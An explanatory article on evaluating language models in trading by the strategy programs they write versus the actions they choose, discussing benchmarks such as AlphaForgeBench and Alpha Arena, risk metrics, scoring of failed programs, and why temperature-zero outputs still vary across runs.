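# Evaluating language models by the programs they write instead of the actions they choose

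## Two ways to test the same model: choosing actions and writing a program

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that can write both instructions, such as "buy", and computer code. Researchers can therefore test how well a model makes decisions, in trading or in a game for instance, in two ways. In direct-action evaluation, they ask the model for each decision as the task unfolds, carry out its answer and score the outcome. In code-generation evaluation, they ask the model to write a strategy program, which turns each observation into an action without calling the model, and then they run the program and score what it does.

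Advocates of generated code say that outsiders can audit its scores, that repeating the test gives the same scores, and that the scores distinguish models better. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) make this case most fully in *AlphaForgeBench*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) in which models write trading strategies. They built it after finding that models asked directly for trades gave different answers from one run to the next, and they describe the change as a move "from black-box trading to white-box logic generation".

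### Tests in which the model chooses every action

In a direct-action test, software sends the model a prompt describing the current situation, the model replies with an action, and the software carries it out. The software then sends a new prompt describing the changed situation, and the loop repeats. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran this loop on 21 models for 50 days, using live prices for US stocks and for Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Each prompt contained the model's current holdings, the latest prices and recent news. The model replied with the percentage of its money to put into each asset.

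*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used past prices instead. Each model started with 100,000 dollars and could trade 20 large American stocks over the 82 market days from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Every day, the model looked over all the stocks, picked some for closer study, and chose to increase, decrease or hold each position.

The best-known test of this kind, Alpha Arena, uses real money. In October 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six models 10,000 dollars each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Nof1 called each model every two to three minutes, according to its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. At each call, the model could bet on a rise, bet on a fall, hold or close, and it returned a size, a short justification, a confidence score and an exit plan. In one trade, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought bitcoin with twentyfold leverage, meaning a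 position twenty times the money staked on it, and held it for 15 hours and 44 minutes. The model could have closed the position at any of 443 consecutive calls, but the sale was triggered by a price target it had set when it bought, so even this test involves a little rule-writing.

Four of the six models finished with a loss, as Protos reported in *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. In a later round, eight models traded US technology stocks under four sets of instructions, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg story that ThinkAdvisor (2026) reprinted. Under one set, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. The models clearly behaved differently, but they might not rank the same way a second time. Nof1 itself lists small samples and a short trading period among the flaws of the first season. Season two had still not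 started in late November 2026, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

*StockBench* is a backtest, meaning it runs trading decisions against past prices to see what they would have earned. Backtests are inexpensive, and anyone with the data can repeat them, but a language model's training data may cover the period being tested. For example, a model tested in 2026 on trades from March 2020 has already been trained on text about that month's crash. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using months after the end of the models' training data. Yu and colleagues avoided it by running their test live, but nobody can repeat a live test over the same 50 days.

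### Tests in which the model writes the program

In code-generation evaluation the model sees a description of the task and of the data that the program will receive, and it replies with code. It may write the code once, or revise it between rounds of a game after seeing the results. A few symbols make the difference from direct action exact. Write M for the model, *o* for an observation, *a* for an action and π for the strategy program, and read "~" as "drawn, partly by chance, from". Direct action is then

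$$a_t \sim M(o_1,\dots,o_t) \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

while generated code is

$$\pi \sim M(\text{task}), \qquad \text{then} \quad a_t = \pi(o_1,\dots,o_t) \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

Chance enters at every step when the model chooses actions, but only once, during the writing, when it writes a program. After that, the program gives the same result on every run, provided that it does not call a random-number generator and the data stay fixed. People can also inspect the strategy program, which is an intermediate artifact that the model produces between receiving the task and the final outcome. They can inspect a list of trades too, but it contains only what the model did on the days covered by the test.

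The idea of using code as a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with language models comes from robotics. Earlier systems mostly had a language model pick from a fixed list of skills. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had it write the control program instead, so that "move rightwards until you see the apple" became a loop that checks the camera and keeps the robot moving. Their main aim was to control robots, but they also published a set of robot-programming problems for grading later language models. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a family of systems, from single robots to swarms, in which a model controls its environment through the code it generates.

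### How the trading tests keep score

Total return is the percentage by which the account grew or shrank. It ignores how rough the ride was, so trading tests add measures of risk. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, that is, how widely they scatter around their average. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low point. With V for the value of the account and P for the highest value it has reached so far, the formula that Chen and colleagues use amounts to

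$$\text{MDD} = \min_t \left( \frac{V_t}{P_t} - 1 \right),$$

which gives a negative number; other tests report the same fall as a positive one.

The Sharpe ratio combines return and risk. William Sharpe, the economist behind it, describes it in his list of *Articles and Papers* as a measure of return per unit of risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (what the money would have earned in a safe deposit), divided by the standard deviation of the returns:

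$$S = \frac{\text{mean}(R_p - R_f)}{\sigma_p}.$$

Two strategies with the same average return can therefore have very different Sharpe ratios, with the steadier one scoring higher. Tests also differ in how they compute the ratio. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), a paper on automated portfolios, uses the US federal funds rate as the risk-free rate and annualises the daily ratio by multiplying it by the square root of 252, roughly the number of trading days in a year. *CSTrader* (2026), a test set in a market for virtual game items, assumes a flat risk-free rate of 2%. In the Alpha Arena trade above, the prompt showed a Sharpe ratio of 0.026 for an account that had gained 23% in under three days, so that figure was presumably never annualised. Comparing Sharpe ratios from different tests therefore requires checking how each test computed them.

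### A six-day example

In this example, a stock closes at 100, 102, 101, 105, 103 and 108 on six successive days. All trades happen at the closing price, without costs, and the trader is always either fully invested or fully in cash.

A model choosing its own actions buys on day 1, holds, and ends 8.0% up. The tester then repeats the test with the same model, prompt and prices. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each word, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. Suppose the temperature is above zero and the second run is the same as the first, except that the model sells on day 3 at 101 and buys back on day 4 at 105. It misses the rise between those two trades and ends 3.9% up. The spread of scores across repeated runs of the same model under the same settings is called run-to-run variance.

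The tester asks the same model for a rule instead. The model writes a program that holds the stock whenever the close is at or above the mean of the last three closes. On the first two days, the program uses the mean of the closes so far. When the tester asks again, the model writes nearly the same program, with "above" in place of "at or above".

| Day | Close | Mean of last three closes | Program with "at or above" | Program with "above" |
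|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.0 | stock | cash |
| 2 | 102 | 101.0 | stock | stock |
| 3 | 101 | 101.0 | stock | cash |
| 4 | 105 | 102.7 | stock | stock |
| 5 | 103 | 103.0 | stock | cash |
| 6 | 108 | 105.3 | stock | stock |

On days 1, 3 and 5 the close equals the mean. The "at or above" program stays invested throughout and earns 8.0%. The "above" program loses 2.9%, because it buys at 102 and sells at 101, then buys at 105 and sells at 103. It buys once more on the last day, too late to earn anything. Each program gives the same result every time it is run on these prices.

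The risk measures for the four records look like this, with daily figures and a risk-free rate of zero:

| Record | Total return | Volatility | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, first run | 8.0% | 3.0% | −1.9% | 0.53 |
| Actions, second run | 3.9% | 2.7% | −2.9% | 0.29 |
| Program with "at or above" | 8.0% | 3.0% | −1.9% | 0.53 |
| Program with "above" | −2.9% | 0.9% | −2.9% | −0.67 |

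The losing program has by far the lowest volatility, but only because it spends most of the week in cash. Annualising the winners' Sharpe ratio of 0.53 in the usual way gives about 8.5, an absurd figure to base on five daily returns from a week in which the price rose.

The first and third rows are identical, but the tester can predict more from a program than from the model's direct choices. If the stock closes at 104 on day 7, the mean of the last three closes will be 105, so a reader can work out in advance that the "at or above" program will sell. To find out what the model would do when choosing its own actions, the tester has to call it, perhaps several times. The code also shows that the two programs trade differently because of one comparison sign. Nothing comparable explains why the second direct run sold on day 3. The model may have given a justification, but that is more text from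 the same model, and the sale did not follow from it in the way that a trade follows from a line of code.

Fixing the program has not removed chance from the test. The same model's two samples of code scored 8.0% and −2.9%, a wider gap than between its two direct runs. The prices in this example are contrived, with three exact ties in six days, and one word will seldom matter so much with real prices. But the example shows that repeatable execution does not limit how much scores vary from one generated program to another. How much they vary in practice can only be found by experiment.

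### Three claims that can fail separately

Zhang and colleagues call strategies written as code "auditable intermediate artifacts", and the project page, FinBrain Lab's *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), describes evaluation by generated code as "highly reproducible, and more discriminative than direct-trading baselines". These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can use the record to identify and check the rule behind each action. The six-day programs are close to fully auditable. A program of two thousand lines with eighty interacting thresholds would be just as repeatable, but its readers might not be able to tell why it sold on a given day.

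Reproducibility is the degree to which repeating an evaluation gives the same result, and here it depends on which part one repeats. One can run the same program on the same prices, ask the model for a new program, or run the program on a different year of prices. In the example, the "above" program gives the same result every time it runs on the same prices, but results vary widely when the model that wrote it is asked for a new program.

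Discriminative power is how well a test's scores distinguish, relative to the noise, between models that differ in the ability it is meant to measure. The two six-day programs came from the same model, yet they differed by nearly eleven percentage points, and another draw might reverse their order. If they had come from two different models, the gap would have looked like a clear win. Large differences in score are therefore no evidence of discriminative power until someone compares them with how much each model's own scores vary. Readable and repeatable programs don't guarantee discriminative power either, since every model would score zero if they all wrote programs that stay in cash. Conversely, a long live contest might reliably separate a strong model from a weak one even though no one could rerun it or explain its trades.

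A code-generation test could meet all three claims and still lack construct validity, meaning that it might not measure the ability it is said to measure. A bank might learn little from it about how a model would behave if it had to trade by itself every day as news came in. Zhang and colleagues accept that choosing actions and writing strategies "probe different abilities". If so, a steadier score for writing strategies cannot simply replace an unsteady score for trading.

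## How an evaluation by generated code works

Researchers who score a model on the programs it writes need questions to ask it, a fixed format for the programs, data to run them on and a rule for turning the results into a score. *AlphaForgeBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, is the most detailed example from trading. Other benchmarks differ from it mainly in how they handle errors and score the programs.

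### From published strategies to test questions

Zhang and colleagues first collected trading strategies from brokers' research reports, investment platforms, academic papers and open-source code. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to extract the strategies, and had 3,176 after removing duplicates. About four-fifths of these spread money across many assets or trade several assets together. Zhang and colleagues set those aside for later work and kept the 633 that trade a single asset, so that scores would depend on when a program buys and sells, not on how it divides its money.

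The tested models receive each strategy as a query of three to eight English sentences. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rewrite the original strategies into these queries, using only prices, trading volume and standard indicators calculated from them. Some of the originals relied on neural networks, options prices or lists of pending orders, which GPT-5.2 had to replace with rough equivalents such as moving averages. The 633 queries come from real strategies, but some are probably quite far from what the original researchers proposed.

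GPT-5.2 also wrote 270 new queries at three levels, which differ in how much of the strategy the tested model has to supply. The examples in this table are simplified.

| Level | What the query contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: translate a rule | Every indicator, number and condition | Buy when the 14-day RSI is below 30 and sell when it is above 70 |
| 2: fill in the gaps | An outline with some numbers missing | Buy when the stock looks oversold but the long-term trend is up |
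| 3: design a strategy | Only a goal and some limits | Earn steady returns in a sideways market without large drawdowns |

RSI, the relative strength index, compares a stock's recent gains with its recent losses on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{RSI} = 100 - \frac{100}{1 + \text{average gain}/\text{average loss}}.$$

If the average gain is half the average loss, the RSI is about 33. Traders often call a stock "oversold" when its RSI is below 30, so a model that has learned this convention can fill the gap in the level 2 example.

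Each level has easy, medium and hard grades, with 30 queries in each. An easy query at level 1 has one rule for buying and one for selling, while a hard one has at least four nested conditions and an order of priority for resolving conflicts. Level 1 mostly tests whether a model can turn instructions into code. The model has to come up with the trading idea only at level 3, so an average over all 270 queries combines scores for quite different skills.

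GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash helped to build the queries and are also among the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. A model might find its own phrasing easier to follow. The models rank in much the same order on the 633 queries as on the 270, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the constructed queries don't favour any model. But GPT-5.2 wrote the final wording of both sets, so an advantage from familiar wording would appear in both, and comparing the rankings would not reveal it. The advantage can't have been very large, since GPT-5.2 finished near the bottom on returns.

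### What the model receives and what it returns

Every tested model receives the same prompt apart from the query. The prompt contains a description of the data, the query itself, and a list of more than 120 indicators with their formulas. The data come as a table with one row per day and columns for prices, volume and indicators. The model replies with Python code. Stripped of its packaging, a program for the level 1 example could look like this:

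```python
def decide(table):
    rsi = table["rsi_14"].iloc[-1]               # the latest value
    if rsi < 30:
        return {"signal": 1, "position": 1.0}    # buy with all the money
    if rsi > 70:
        return {"signal": -1, "position": 0.0}   # sell everything
    return {"signal": 0, "position": 0.0}        # change nothing
```

The backtest engine, the software that runs the program, reads the signal and carries out the trade. A signal of 0 leaves the account unchanged, whatever the position number next to it. The format has to be strict because the engine runs tens of thousands of these programs and no one corrects them by hand.

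The paper is inconsistent about what code the model has to write. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues describe a function that takes in a table and returns a whole series of signals. In the full prompt, printed in an appendix, the model has to write a Python class that returns one decision for the current day. This difference could matter because, if a function received all five years of prices at once, a badly written one could use tomorrow's price to decide today's trade. That error is impossible in a program that runs day by day and receives only past prices.

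According to the main text, models may also invent their own indicators, but the prompt forbids it. Trading costs are 0.1% per trade in the main text and zero in the appendix. The typical program made 100 to 200 trades over the five years. At 0.1% each, 150 trades would use up about 14% of the money, so anyone repeating the test needs to know which setting produced the published scores.

### Running the programs

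Zhang and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model wrote five separate programs for every query, so that its average score would not depend on one lucky or unlucky attempt. For the 633 queries they set the temperature to 0.7, and for the other 270 they ran everything twice, at 0.7 and at zero. The total is

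$$633 \times 6 \times 5 \;+\; 270 \times 6 \times 5 \times 2 = 35{,}190 \text{ programs}.$$

Each program then ran separately on bitcoin, ether and the shares of Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, using daily prices from 1 January 2021 to 1 January 2026. At each step, the program could use data from the previous 300 days. It could hold the asset or cash, but it could not borrow money or bet on a fall in price. The engine ignored slippage, which is the difference between the price a trader expects and the price they get.

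For every run, Zhang and colleagues calculated the annual return, volatility, maximum drawdown and Sharpe ratio. They also calculated the Calmar ratio, which is the annual return divided by the maximum drawdown, and the Sortino ratio, which is like the Sharpe ratio but counts only downward movements as risk.

Much of this five-year period probably overlaps with the models' training data. That knowledge is harder to exploit by writing a program than by choosing trades, because the same program has to run on all seven assets. A program could still contain a rule such as "buy in January 2023", since the table includes dates, but anyone reading the code would notice it. A model may also have read many articles saying that buying technology stocks after a fall was profitable in these years, and it may write a rule to do that. Someone reading the code couldn't tell whether such a rule came from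 good judgement or from hindsight.

### One attempt or several

In *AlphaForgeBench*, the model writes each program in one attempt, without seeing any error messages. Depending on the model, between 96.4% and 99.2% of queries led to code that ran. The ability to correct errors matters much more on harder programming tasks.

*QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 descriptions of trading strategies, most of them from Reddit, the charting site TradingView and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The models had to write a program for each strategy in Backtrader, a widely used Python backtesting toolkit with many conventions of its own. One version of the test allowed a single attempt per strategy, while the other gave the model an error report after each failure and allowed up to ten turns.

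| Model | Success on the first attempt | Rank | Success within ten turns | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 1 | 97.5% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2% | 2 | 95.0% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67.5% | 4 | 89.8% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.0% | 6 | 96.0% | 2 |

Repair changed the order of the models and brought the best ones closer together. The top eight scores spanned 16 percentage points on the first attempt but less than 8 after repairs. Knowing Backtrader's conventions by heart improves a model's first-attempt score, while making good use of error messages improves its score after repairs. A company that lets its models run and debug their own code would learn more from the scores after repairs.

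Researchers can also let a model revise a working program after seeing how it performed. SysTradeBench (Keung, Chen and Song, 2026) does something similar by having models build, test and patch trading systems. In CodeClash, a tournament between programs, models rewrite their code between rounds. Revision is closer to how programmers work, but each revision calls the model again, so chance affects the result more than once. In trading, a model that sees its results on certain prices can also adjust the program until it does well on exactly those prices, so the final score should come from prices that the model had no feedback on.

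### What to do with programs that fail

A program that crashes has no return or Sharpe ratio. If researchers leave crashed programs out of the average, they score each model only on the queries it could handle, which helps models that fail on the hardest ones. This can't distort the averages in *AlphaForgeBench* much, because its pass rates are above 96%. It would in *QuantCode-Bench*, where 26.8% of all first attempts compiled but crashed during the backtest.

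Giving failed programs a return of zero would rank a program that crashes above one that runs and loses money. A program that runs but never trades because its conditions are too strict would also rank above the one that loses money. This happened in 17.8% of first attempts in *QuantCode-Bench*, which counts both crashes and programs that never trade as failures. It can do this easily because it scores programs as passing or failing instead of ranking them by profit.

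*Market-Bench* (2025) has a different solution. Its score is an error, so lower is better, and a program that doesn't run gets a fixed baseline error. This can also produce odd rankings. If the baseline is 1,000, a model whose code never runs has an average error of 1,000. A model with errors of 10 in four rounds and 10,000 in the fifth has an average of 2,008, so it ranks lower even though four of its programs were nearly perfect. Errors in *Market-Bench* do vary by orders of magnitude, so its separate count of how often each model's code ran is as important as the average error.

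### Scoring by profit, by a reference or by a judge

Zhang and colleagues score programs by the returns they earn and the risks they take. This makes sense at level 3, where the model chooses the strategy and there is no single correct program. It works less well at level 1, where the model translates a strategy given in the query. If that strategy is bad, a perfect translation will get a bad score, and a program that omits the rule for selling may get a better one because it keeps holding a stock that rises.

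*Market-Bench* avoids this by comparing each program with a reference implementation, which is a program that the researchers treat as correct. Thirteen models had to write backtests for three well-known strategies:

- buying and selling Microsoft shares on a schedule;
- pairs trading, a bet that the prices of Coca-Cola and Pepsi will return to their usual relationship after drifting apart;
- delta hedging, in which a trader keeps adjusting a holding of Microsoft shares to cancel out the price risk of options on them.

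For each program, the score is the mean absolute error. If *m* stands for the figures that the model's program produces, such as profit and drawdown, and *r* for the matching figures from the reference, then

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - r_i|.$$

A program can lose money and still score perfectly, as long as the reference loses the same amount. This scoring also catches mistakes that a check for crashes would miss. For example, code from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max ran every time but sometimes calculated the wrong profits. Typical errors among the models included using the wrong ratio between the two stocks in pairs trading and mistiming the hedge.

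*BacktestBench* (Wang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) uses reference answers on a larger scale, with 18,246 questions and answers. Some questions require a model to calculate a performance measure, and others require it to pick the right stock, strategy or parameter.

Scoring against a reference requires a question with one right answer, so it can't be used for level 3 queries. Even a full description can be ambiguous. If it doesn't specify whether to trade at today's closing price or tomorrow's opening price, two sensible programs will earn different amounts, and the one that differs from the reference will look wrong. *Market-Bench* also measures errors in absolute amounts, so errors on different strategies aren't comparable.

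Khoroshilov and colleagues use another language model as a judge to read the code. A program must compile, run on past prices and make at least one trade before it reaches the judge. The judge checks whether the program uses the right indicators, follows the described rules and is more than a generic template. Unlike comparison with a reference, this method can accept several different programs for the same description. But the judge can make mistakes, and its verdict might change between runs.

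The judge had little influence on first attempts. It rejected 2.7% of them, while 48.2% passed, so it approved about 95% of the programs that reached it. Perhaps models that write a working strategy usually write the right one, or perhaps the judge is lenient. Human experts would have to check a sample of its verdicts to find out. After repairs the judge rejected 5.6% of programs, partly because many more of them reached it. Error messages help a model fix a crash, but they are less useful when its code implements the wrong strategy.

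### The argument for testing models this way

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why writing a strategy should be a better test than trading directly. Code separates reasoning from execution and keeps track of state over time, and writing it resembles the work of quantitative researchers, who design trading strategies for banks and funds.

Prices and indicators change gradually, but a trading model has to choose between buying, holding and selling. When the evidence is nearly balanced, a tiny change in the input can change the model's choice. Having the model write code separates reasoning from execution. The model has to state the boundary between actions only once, and the program applies it the same way every day.

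This is right about repeatability, but a program can be just as sensitive to small changes as a model. In the six-day example, the program with "above" switched between stock and cash every day. Zhang and colleagues complain that models trading directly lack inertia and a margin of tolerance, but a program has these only if its author includes them. The RSI program has a margin because it buys below 30, sells above 70 and changes nothing in between.

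The claim about state is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues write that a model choosing actions has no natural memory of what it recently bought or sold, whereas generated code "inherently preserves internal states and logic across the entire time series". But their own prompt requires a "stateless strategy" and includes the instruction "Do NOT track or infer current position from historical data." The program receives the table of prices and indicators, but not its position or cash. GPT-5.2, which wrote the queries, was likewise told not to use phrases such as "if already in position".

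The RSI program shows how this works in practice:

| Day | RSI | Program's answer | Account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | buy | stock |
| 2 | 45 | change nothing | stock |
| 3 | 72 | sell | cash |
| 4 | 45 | change nothing | cash |

The RSI is the same on days 2 and 4, and so is the program's answer. The account holds stock on day 2 and cash on day 4 only because the engine keeps a record of earlier trades. Part of the continuity therefore comes from the harness, the software around the program. The model's code contributes a rule that stays the same from day to day.

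Researchers could give the same harness to a model that chooses its own actions. Zhang and colleagues partly did so in their test of direct trading, where a model could answer "hold" and the software left its position unchanged. Software therefore kept track of the position in both tests, but the models received different inputs. Those writing code received a query, which at level 1 contained a complete strategy, while those trading directly received prices and indicators and had to devise their own strategy. A fairer comparison would give both the same query and the same engine. A model that had to follow the RSI rule by choosing an action every day might be much steadier than a model without any rule.

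Zhang and colleagues list the lack of firm limits, such as minimum holding periods, among the causes of erratic trading by models that trade directly. But they warn that a better score with such limits may reflect the engineering rather than the model's financial reasoning. This is a fair objection to giving these models more support, but it also applies to their own engine, which performs part of the task for every program.

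The ban on memory also excludes some common strategies. A stop-loss usually means selling when the price has fallen a certain percentage below what the trader paid, which a program can't do if it can't remember the purchase price. Programs can normally store such information easily, so a different benchmark could test whether models write code that handles it correctly, but *AlphaForgeBench* can't provide much evidence on that.

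The comparison with quantitative researchers is reasonable, since they write rules and leave the trading to software. But researchers also look at the data, test an idea, change it and test it again on prices they haven't used yet. In *AlphaForgeBench* the model writes its program without seeing any prices or results. The build, test and patch cycle that Keung and colleagues use is closer to the real job. Managing a portfolio of many assets is also closer. More than two-thirds of the strategies that Zhang and colleagues collected do this, but they tested none of those.

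## Why scores based on actions change from run to run

Zhang and colleagues base their case against direct action on an experiment with the six models that also wrote strategies. Each model traded bitcoin once a day, at no cost, from 1 January 2025 to 1 January 2026, a period recent enough that the models had probably not trained on its prices. The daily prompt contained the past 30 days of prices and trading volumes and common indicators such as the RSI. The model had to answer with one word. BUY put all the model's money into bitcoin, SELL converted everything to cash and HOLD changed nothing.

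Every model went through the year ten times, five at temperature zero and five at 0.7. The prices and instructions stayed the same, so any difference between runs at the same temperature came from the model or the servers running it.

| Model | Agreement at temperature 0 | Agreement at 0.7 | Days with any disagreement, at 0 | Returns at 0 | Returns at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4% | 59.4% | 95.7% | −50% to about zero | – |
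| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76.7% | 73.0% | 88.4% | −40% to −10% | −40% to +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.0% | 79.0% | 65.8% | −30% to +10% | −30% to +10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.9% | 67.9% | 53.7% | −40% to +10% | −30% to −10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 81.4% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 87.5% | 39.9% | −20% to +5% | −15% to +10% |

Zhang and colleagues report only approximate returns, and their figures sometimes conflict. They give the gain from DeepSeek's best run at temperature zero as 10% in one passage and 40% in another. Whichever figure is right, returns varied widely between runs, so someone who ran Claude once could have reported a gain of 10% or a loss of 30%.

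Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness, but it helped little. GPT-5.2's runs differed on about 40% of days with or without this change. DeepSeek's runs matched more often at zero, but their returns were further apart.

### How much agreement is chance

Zhang and colleagues also compared the runs in pairs and found that any two of Gemini 3 Pro's runs at temperature zero chose the same action on only 36% to 48% of days. For GPT-5.2 the figure was 88.2%, and the other four models fell in between. GPT-5.2 was steadier than Gemini 3 Pro, but its high agreement comes partly from how rarely it trades, since about 80% of its answers were HOLD.

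Suppose a model answers HOLD on 80% of days, BUY on 10% and SELL on 10%, and picks the days at random. Two runs of this model have nothing to do with each other, but they still agree on

$$0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66$$

or 66% of days. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement, *p*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>:

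$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 0 when two runs agree no more than unrelated runs would, and 1 when they always agree. When two runs agree 88% of the time, kappa is (0.88 − 0.66) / 0.34, or about 0.65.

Even that overstates GPT-5.2's consistency. Its five runs form ten pairs, and on days when the runs aren't unanimous, at most six pairs can agree, which happens when four runs match and one differs. The runs disagreed on 39.9% of days, so their average pairwise agreement can be at most 1 − 0.4 × 0.399, or 84%, and their kappa at most about 0.53.

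The published 88.2% must therefore measure something else, probably the average share of runs that chose the day's most popular action. That is also the most likely meaning of "agreement" in the table. This interpretation fits the results for Gemini 3 Pro, whose 61.4% on this measure corresponds to pairwise agreement of 36% to 48%. If it is right, GPT-5.2's pairwise agreement was close to 80% and its kappa about 0.4. The gap between the most and least consistent models is then 88% versus 61% on the published measure, or roughly 80% versus 42% in pairwise agreement. Comparing 88% with 42% would mix the two measures.

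Gemini 3 Pro's runs hardly resemble one another. Unrelated runs that use three actions equally often agree 33% of the time by chance, and more often if one action dominates, as HOLD did here. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore at most about 0.22 for Gemini's two most similar runs.

High agreement isn't a sign of skill, of course. A model that answers HOLD every day agrees with itself perfectly and never trades.

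### Sampling

The simplest source of variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. For example, if a model gives HOLD a score of 2.0, BUY 1.5 and SELL 0.5, the probabilities at a temperature of 0.7 are about 62%, 30% and 7%. Two runs with the same prompt then produce the same action only 49% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of HOLD approaches 100%.

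Testers can keep randomness and still get repeatable results by fixing the seed, the starting value for the formula that produces a computer's random numbers. The same seed gives the same draws. But Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that a fixed seed reproduces an output only if the model, the prompt, the decoding settings and the numerical details of the computation also stay fixed. A seed can't stop a news page from changing between runs, and it usually can't control what happens inside a company's servers.

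### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A language model's scores for the next token depend very slightly on how busy the service is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), split up their sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. Many engineers had blamed the random order in which a GPU's many cores finish their work. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025,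 showed that this explanation is mostly wrong, because a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in 8. The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. On a separate speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

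Rounding errors are tiny, so they change a token only when the two best candidates are almost tied. Near-ties are more likely to occur somewhere in a long answer. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a one-token answer would stay the same 99.9% of the time and a thousand-token answer only 37% of the time. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference. A trading model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is therefore more exposed to this problem than one that answers at once. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that the problem is especially severe in reasoning models.

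### Deterministic serving since 2025

Developers quickly adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, and its main rival, vLLM, also took up the approach. The main drawback is that deterministic inference is slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%, but Gond and colleagues measured a worse case. Their server produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, because all 11 then had to use the slower kernels.

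Researchers have since looked for methods with less overhead. In Gond and colleagues' method, the server generates text at full speed, recomputes it in a fixed order and redoes whatever doesn't match. More than half of their requests needed no corrections. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work so that the kernels always receive inputs of a repeatable shape.

The causes described here are not a complete list. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published kernels written by AI agents for which batch size is relevant, and found that 19 gave results that depended on the batch. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) excludes batching by sending requests one at a time, and studies differences that arise when a server sometimes reuses stored work from an earlier prompt and sometimes computes everything afresh. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software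 moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Two laboratories could each get the same score on every run and still disagree with each other because they use different hardware or software.

Zhang and colleagues mention rounding and routing noise as possible causes of the differences at temperature zero. Routing noise occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their internal networks. The researchers couldn't determine how much either contributed because they had no control over the companies' servers. Anyone can download DeepSeek V3.2, so a researcher could investigate this by repeating the bitcoin year on a private server, once with ordinary kernels and once with batch-invariant ones.

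### How one different answer becomes a different return

In the bitcoin experiment, a small difference in actions could cause a large difference in returns, because HOLD keeps the current position. For example, two runs might both start in cash. On day 1, one answers BUY and the other HOLD, and then both answer HOLD for 19 days. They agree on 19 of the 20 days, or 95%, but one owns bitcoin the whole time and the other never does. If bitcoin rises 15%, their returns differ by 15 percentage points. So models whose runs agree fairly often can still have widely scattered returns.

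Conversely, two runs can give different answers that have the same effect. If both already own bitcoin and one answers BUY while the other answers HOLD, they count as disagreeing although neither account changes. Comparing what the runs owned each day would have been more informative than comparing their answers.

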